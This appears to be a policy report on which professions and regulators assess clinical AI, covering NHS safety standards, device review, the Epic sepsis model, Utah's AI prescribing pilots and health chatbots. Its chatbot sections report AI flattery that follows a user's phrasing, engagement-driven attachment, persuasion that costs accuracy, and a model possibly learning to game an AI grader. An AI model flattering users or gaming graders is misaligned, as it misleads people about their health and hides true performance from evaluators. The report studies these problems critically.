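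The standards also have less legal force than NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* suggests when it calls compliance mandatory. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the present versions, which date from 2018. This means they have to take the standards into account but may depart from them for a good reason.

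Two changes in the law allow stricter requirements. Since 7 July 2025, new information standards have carried a duty to comply, and since 5 February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. Neither change tightened the existing standards, but NHS England will probably use both powers when it revises them.

That revision is under way. NHS England began its review in December 2024, partly because of the clinical risks of AI, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reports. It held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and named AI governance among the gaps. They also thought nobody checked compliance well enough. The participants included clinical safety officers, who have an interest in keeping the role, but also manufacturers, who have to pay for it. A public consultation ran from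 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

For AI, the new versions should at least require measured error rates instead of estimates, and a new assessment whenever a supplier replaces the underlying model. The 2018 versions were written when suppliers delivered a finished system and rarely changed it.

### Medical-device regulators

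Whether clinical software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A program that looks for fractures on X-rays is a device, but one that books appointments is not. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such products itself before they go on sale. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) leaves most of that work to approved bodies, independent organisations that it designates and supervises. Makers of the lowest-risk devices may declare for themselves that their products meet the rules.

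An FDA review team usually has a lead reviewer, often an engineer or scientist, who brings in other specialists as needed. For the fracture program, the engineer would ask what happens when a hospital uses a different brand of X-ray machine, and how the maker controls changes to the software. The statistician would check that no patient appeared in both the training and the test images, and that the maker set the threshold for a "fracture" before seeing the results. The clinician would ask who decided which test patients really had a fracture, and whether the program misses the kinds of fracture that matter most.

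Human factors specialists join the assessment when a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm. FDA guidance suggests that makers watch at least 15 people from each group of users try the device. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). A test of this size is adequate for finding common mistakes but is likely to miss rare ones.

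This is a broader mix of professions than either AISI or the US centre names in its job advertisements. Device regulators' work has little to do with the institutes' work, because a device regulator examines one product for one stated purpose. When a product is built on a general language model, though, they could use each other's knowledge, since AISI knows how to find the model's hidden weaknesses and device reviewers know which of those would injure a patient. Even without a legal route for passing on findings, AISI could help the MHRA as it has helped HSE.

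The device approach is also hard to apply to general models. It suits software with a narrow task, because a reviewer can measure performance on a limited set of cases. Bressman (2026) points out in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that one generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any such model. American law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and companies work hard to keep their products outside the definition of a device.

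### A sepsis alarm that hospitals trusted

Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, included a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. The model was an older and much simpler kind of AI, and few outsiders had checked it. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

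Patients developed sepsis in 6.6% of the stays. At the alarm setting the researchers examined, the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning that it raised an alarm for a third of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%, so it stayed silent for 83% of the others. For every 1,000 stays, that gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
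| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

In the study, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or two in three cases, and seven in eight of its alarms were false.

A statistician would first notice that overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the model was right in about 80% of stays, while a model that never raised an alarm would have been right in 93%. Another measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

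The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the hospital uses the model. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 45% of alarms would be correct in an intensive care unit where 30% of patients had sepsis, compared with about 4% on a ward where 2% did.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how the onset of sepsis was defined, which is a question for clinicians. Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A Michigan researcher replied that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which were "imprecise" and not what mattered to patients (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and a statistician could have analysed them perfectly without knowing that they were a poor record of when a patient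 fell ill.

Clinicians would also ask whether the alarm added to what they already knew. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. It raised 181 alarms per 1,000 stays, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alarms to find one such patient.

An engineer could have predicted some of this by examining the inputs, which included orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. In 2024 Michigan researchers published a further test of the original model. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay, but 53% of the time when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that the doctor suspects an infection.

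The nurses who receive the alarms would notice the false ones within a shift or two. A human factors specialist would ask what the nurses stopped doing to respond, and how soon they began to ignore the alarm, as the drivers did in the forklift example. The Michigan study used past records, from which researchers could count alarms but not learn how staff would behave.

Sepsis models have improved since. Epic rebuilt its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. In the same year, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that in five hospitals using a different system, patients with sepsis were about 19% less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the system's alert within three hours. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some of the difference may reflect how busy the ward was or how obvious the illness was. In April 2024 the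 FDA authorised an AI sepsis test from the company Prenosis, so federal reviewers had now examined at least one such product before hospitals bought it.

### Human factors research on clinical AI

Mark Sujan, a British human factors specialist, has studied how AI changes the work of patient care. He and safety engineers at the University of York, including Habli, interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an AI-controlled infusion pump that would adjust a patient's medication by itself in intensive care. They then grouped the answers by theme.

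The interviews revealed effects that a test of the pump's dosing would miss. A nurse who adjusts a pump by hand notices when a patient needs more of a drug every hour, which may be the first sign of deterioration. If the pump makes the change, somebody has to design a way for the nurse to find out. Nurses also visit the bedside to adjust the pump, and patients value the visit. The researchers concluded that assurance focused too much on the technology, and that many developers did not know the existing standards for safe design.

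Sujan also led a 2021 white paper for the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. It lists eight matters to consider when designing and using health care AI. Four concern the individual user: workload, awareness of what is happening, over-reliance on the machine, and whether its explanations justify trust. The other four are teamwork between people and AI, training, relationships between staff and patients, and ethics. The paper's main recommendation is to assess the AI as part of the clinical system in which people will use it, and to involve human factors specialists from the design stage.

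Twenty-six interviews about an imagined pump can reveal hazards but not how common they are. The white paper also did not test whether hospitals that follow its advice have fewer accidents. The sepsis model gives some independent support, because its timing and the demands on staff were much of what made it unhelpful. England's clinical safety officers could use the eight topics now as prompts when they draw up a hazard log.

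### Utah lets AI prescribe

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software writes a patient's first prescription. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the company Nolla Health offers acne treatment from $4.99 a month, and that physicians review the software's work in three stages. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The software can choose only approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne.

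ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages as the company described them:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or case the software refers |

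ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

#### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

If a harm affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

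| True rate of the harm | Chance of a case in 100 patients | Chance of a case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The pilot should therefore catch common problems, such as a cream irritating one user in 20, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. If 500 patients pass without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of patients. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the software would more likely than not reach the third stage without a single case, and would then harm about 100 of its next 100,000 patients.

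If the state judges the software on 100 prescriptions, the sample will also be too small to show reliably whether it meets the 95% agreement target. Software that agrees with physicians 90% of the time would pass by luck in about 6% of such trials, and software that agrees 93% of the time would pass in 29%. Software that exactly meets the 95% standard would fail in 38%.

Errors are even harder to detect in smaller groups of patients. Redness is more difficult to see on dark skin. If 2% of patients have very dark skin, the first 100 patients will include about two of them, and 500 will include about ten. Even if the software misjudged one in ten such patients, there would be a 35% chance of it making no errors on those ten. A dermatologist would know to recruit more of these patients, and a statistician could work out how many.

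In the third stage, reviewers see one prescription in ten. If the software issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient whose treatment doesn't work may delete the app without reporting the problem.

These numbers support the English method. A pilot of this size can't measure how often rare harms happen, so somebody has to think of them beforehand. A pharmacist would note on the hazard log that some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. A dermatologist would add conditions that look like acne on a phone camera, and an engineer would add phones that smooth skin automatically. Nolla's fixed list of treatments is a sensible control because it limits how bad a mistake can be, even if nobody knows how often mistakes happen.

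#### What physicians' agreement measures

Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations. This figure would be most informative if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the software's choice, because people asked to approve a draft tend to accept it. It also doesn't measure whether patients' skin improved.

In an earlier Utah pilot, software from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs since January 2026, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In early results reported in ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to physicians. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed them. The software had not harmed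 any patients.

The rise in agreement from 91% to 97% is less reassuring than it looks. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a procedure that sends only disagreements for further review, which can only raise the rate of agreement. If the software and the first physician both overlooked a drug interaction, nobody would review the case again. A statistician would have added a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

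#### Who checked the plans

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, complained on 20 April that it had not been consulted about Doctronic and had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that each prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient may have new side effects or need a different dose. It wanted medical professionals to review every proposal, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

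The state refused the next day, saying that practising specialists had reviewed the plan and suggested many changes, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The physician's approval was a good answer to the immediate danger, but not to what would happen later. The state did offer the board a part in judging future proposals, and Nolla worked with the board before its launch.

The board may struggle to keep up. In the slides *Healthcare AI*, State of Utah officials asked its members for help with about 40 new proposals. The slides' partial list of the state's health AI advisers includes physicians, a pharmacist, a physician assistant, a law professor, a legislator and an investor, but nobody identified as a statistician or human factors specialist. The weaknesses in the pilots' design fall mostly in those two fields. Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. The state's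 contract with Nolla, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows for auditors to check the company's data.

#### A device or a practitioner

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Bressman thinks Doctronic's software is a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

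Bressman would prefer to license such software much as states license doctors, with national standards for entry and supervision afterwards. Licensing would suit a model with many clinical uses better than a separate device review for each use. But states license doctors on the assumption that they will not change much soon after passing their examinations, whereas a company can replace its model overnight. Bressman also accepts that examination results no longer show whether a model is ready to practise. Devising better tests would require the same statisticians, engineers and clinicians as device review.

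Utah is now drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the 24 November draft, which the state may still change before the 2027 session. The draft distinguishes between software that assists a clinician, software that acts first under a written protocol, and software that diagnoses or prescribes without "meaningful review". Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. By this definition, Nolla's patients get meaningful review only in the first stage, which covers 100 people.

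## Which professions assess chatbots that give health advice or emotional support

Many people discuss their symptoms and troubles with general chatbots that are not sold as medical devices. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users (68%) used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). No hospital or GP practice chose the chatbot for them, so no clinical safety officer has assessed it.

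### Why each body can leave it to another

Device rules depend on the maker's stated purpose. A general language model is therefore unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but probably is one if the developer adapts or advertises it for medical use, according to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (MedRegs blog, 2023). In the United States, MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit.

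In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that uses people's own health data. *Regulation by design* (Team Consulting, 2026) quotes a disclaimer that it is "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". OpenAI did not offer it in Britain or the EU because of extra regulatory requirements, according to *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026). The rules therefore delayed the product built for health questions, even though people there already put such questions to ordinary ChatGPT and could still do so.

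Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device because people will use it for diagnosis despite its disclaimer. The MHRA's trials of medical AI give some support for judging such products by more than their stated purpose. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that the language model alone can significantly change how a product built on it behaves, so the maker has to keep checking that the product stays within its intended purpose.

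A consumer regulator can act against a company that misleads its customers, for example with a chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist. It has a weaker case if the company promised nothing and its chatbot got a dose wrong. An AI safety institute could test for such errors, but AISI's mandate focuses on serious security risks, and it could not order a correction. The regulator and the institute therefore both have reason to leave these errors to someone else.

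### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

In September the FTC (2025), the American consumer regulator, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC used a power meant for studies, not for enforcing the law.

The FDA's advisers discussed AI for mental health that November. Law360 noted that several lawsuits the week before had accused OpenAI of releasing an addictive version of ChatGPT that sometimes acted as a "suicide coach". In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. It had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but still none that used generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled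 Medical Devices* proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FTC's next proposal, in July 2026, dealt with accuracy. It would treat developers as probably deceiving customers if they steered a model's answers towards aims customers did not expect, without telling them. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and conflicts with free speech. The proposal also seems to miss the most common danger in health advice, which is that a model designed to be accurate still gives wrong answers.

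American states moved faster, with nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). California's law on companion chatbots lets people sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Lawsuits can compensate families and put pressure on companies, but only after the harm has happened.

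In Britain the MHRA published advice in January 2026 to help people judge the mental health tools they use (Law, 2026, *New MHRA resources prompt clarity on use of digital mental health tools*). In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. It called this a commitment on "AI device regulation" (quoted in Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*), so the effect on chatbots may still depend largely on whether they count as devices. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) had instead recommended extending the Online Safety Act to every type of AI companion.

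None of these federal or British measures requires a general-purpose chatbot to pass a test of its medical advice before release. Developers have mostly done that testing themselves, with clinicians they recruited.

### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The model being tested answers the last message in each conversation, and another model, based on GPT-4.1, marks the answer against a checklist that physicians wrote for that case. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion can add up to 10 points, or subtract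 points if the answer misleads the user.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain. The checklist gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 points each for six less important things, such as asking when the pain began. An answer that does all six but doesn't tell him to call an ambulance gets 30 points out of 40, or 0.75. Averaging scores over thousands of such conversations is useful for comparing models, but a model can have a high average and still give an answer that leads to someone's death.

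National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the best models. The test compares written replies, but a doctor who sees a patient in person can also examine them and notice what they have left out. Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, says in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that checklists written by physicians are a very good way to grade such answers. The HealthBench test is also public, so outsiders can rerun it.

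### OpenAI's work with mental health experts

In October 2025 OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, for users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing model answers, advising on the approach or rating replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these results:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
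|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies meeting OpenAI's definitions in automated tests, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The clinicians rated about 1,800 replies. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The automated scores rose steeply, perhaps partly because OpenAI trained the model to meet the same definitions used in the tests. The clinicians also found a clear improvement, but they compared the update with a different older model, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable.

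A later OpenAI update is meant to help ChatGPT recognise subtle or evolving signs of risks that build up gradually. A test of single replies would miss these signs.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Ratings by clinicians cannot show how daily chatbot use affects people. Kirk and colleagues, most of them at AISI or the University of Oxford, studied these effects in a randomised trial. The 2,028 adults from their survey talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model by altering its internal workings. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. Each person was assigned to one version, and to either emotional conversations or debates about British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and reported back a month later.

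In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions also left people about 6 points sadder at the prospect of the conversations ending, and this sadness grew over the month. Users had become more attached to the chatbot even though they enjoyed it less. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

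Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, not the warmest. This matters because the typical model released in 2025 was slightly on the warm side of the scale. The trial was limited because it lasted only four weeks and relied on self-reports from adults in the general population, presumably few of them in crisis. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes Finnish research with similar findings over longer use.

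Besides attachment, AISI has studied persuasion, and its study in *Science* found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. A health chatbot could have the same problem, and people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health and other personal matters after a 20-minute conversation.

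In April 2026 UK AISI reported that the way users phrase a message affects how much a model flatters them. Someone who writes "this mole is harmless, isn't it?" may therefore get a more comforting answer than someone who asks what the mole could be. AISI has also tested whether models identify themselves as AI when asked. It does this research to learn how models affect people, and does not use it to decide whether a particular chatbot is fit to give health advice.

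### What each profession would notice

A 15-year-old girl might write to a chatbot at one in the morning, for the twentieth night in a row, and say that she has stopped eating and that nobody else understands her.

A **psychiatrist** would ask how long the user has gone without food and whether she is thinking of suicide, because either could make this an emergency. A **psychologist** would pay more attention to her twenty nights of conversations with the chatbot, because together they might have replaced the friends and family she needs, even if each reply was kind and correct.

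A **child-development specialist** would doubt that tests on adults reveal much about a child. A child may know that she is talking to a machine and still feel that it cares about her, and she may be unable to follow advice to "contact a professional" without her parents' help. Ambrose prefers better parental controls to age checks and bans, which could cut children off from useful tools. The specialist could add that parental controls work poorly for a child who is afraid of a parent.

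A **designer** would look for features that keep her using the chatbot at one o'clock, such as a question at the end of every reply or a character that says it missed her. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break. Designers would also assess whether these work, since they know how easily people dismiss a pop-up. AISI is funding a study of design choices in companion apps, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*.

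Someone who has lived with an eating disorder might know which reply would make her end the chat. For example, a helpline number can be good advice and still feel like a dismissal. In its account, OpenAI names clinicians as its expert reviewers but mentions nobody chosen because they had been ill.

The **epidemiologist** asks how many users are at risk. For every 100 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% would mean 150,000 people whose messages explicitly suggest suicidal planning or intent. They are hard to identify reliably because they are such a small share of users. In a group of a million users, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

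The estimate also does not show whether chatbots make suicide more or less likely. People in despair may seek out a chatbot, and using it may have prevented some of their deaths. To find out, an epidemiologist would need to compare injuries and deaths among similar people who do and do not use the chatbot, which requires more than a company's chat records.

### What disagreement means for a pass mark

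The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but some of that agreement is chance. Two raters who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the clinicians' agreement is only about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An independent test found much worse agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a measure where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

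The psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. The first cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, the second about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third about the user's culture and circumstances. The third also wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a score of 2 out of 5 for respecting its limits. The first never gave less than 3. With a pass mark of 3, every reply would pass with the first psychiatrist and at least 92% would fail with the third.

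Averaging experts' scores hides disagreement between them. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 have the same mean as 5, 5 and 2, but in the second case one expert thinks something is badly wrong.

Other studies have found better agreement by asking narrower questions. Clinicians using *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, reached an agreement score of 0.77 after its designers cut down the questions and arranged them in steps. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user (0.80) but much less on whether it endorsed what the user had said (0.40). These measures of agreement are not identical to Jafari's, but the differences in scores are large.

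Agreement among experts is a sensible basis for a minimum standard, although it does not prove them right and a checklist can produce it by leaving out the hard questions. A chatbot should fail if it gives instructions for suicide or ignores a user's plain statement of suicidal intent, even if its average score is high. For disputed qualities such as warmth, assessors could publish the spread of ratings and have a second panel examine any reply that one expert considers dangerous. How many failures to tolerate is partly a political decision, because a stricter chatbot may turn away people who have nobody else to ask.

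Automated marking needs the same care. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared VERA-MH's ratings with those of clinicians. The most common disagreement was over replies that a clinician rated as best practice and the AI judge rated as potentially very harmful. Training a chatbot to score well with such a judge might teach it to avoid good answers.

### Experts whom the developer pays

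OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good reply, had clinicians review them, trained the model to meet them and measured the result. The clinicians may have been frank, but OpenAI decided what to ask them and what to publish. It estimates that undesired replies fell by 65–80% in real conversations, which only OpenAI can see. If the definitions are wrong, the scores can improve without any benefit to users.

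Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but a regulator then examines the data and can refuse the drug. For chatbots, a public assessor would need to pick some of the experts itself, keep its own test conversations secret, and see individual ratings as well as averages. It should also have access to complaints and reports of serious incidents after release. The developers' clinicians would still be useful because they can correct a model months before any outsider sees it.

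The FDA has suggested a modest step in this direction. Developers of general models could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which would help it review medical devices that other companies build on them. But a developer would not need to file anything about its own chatbot if the chatbot does not count as a medical device.
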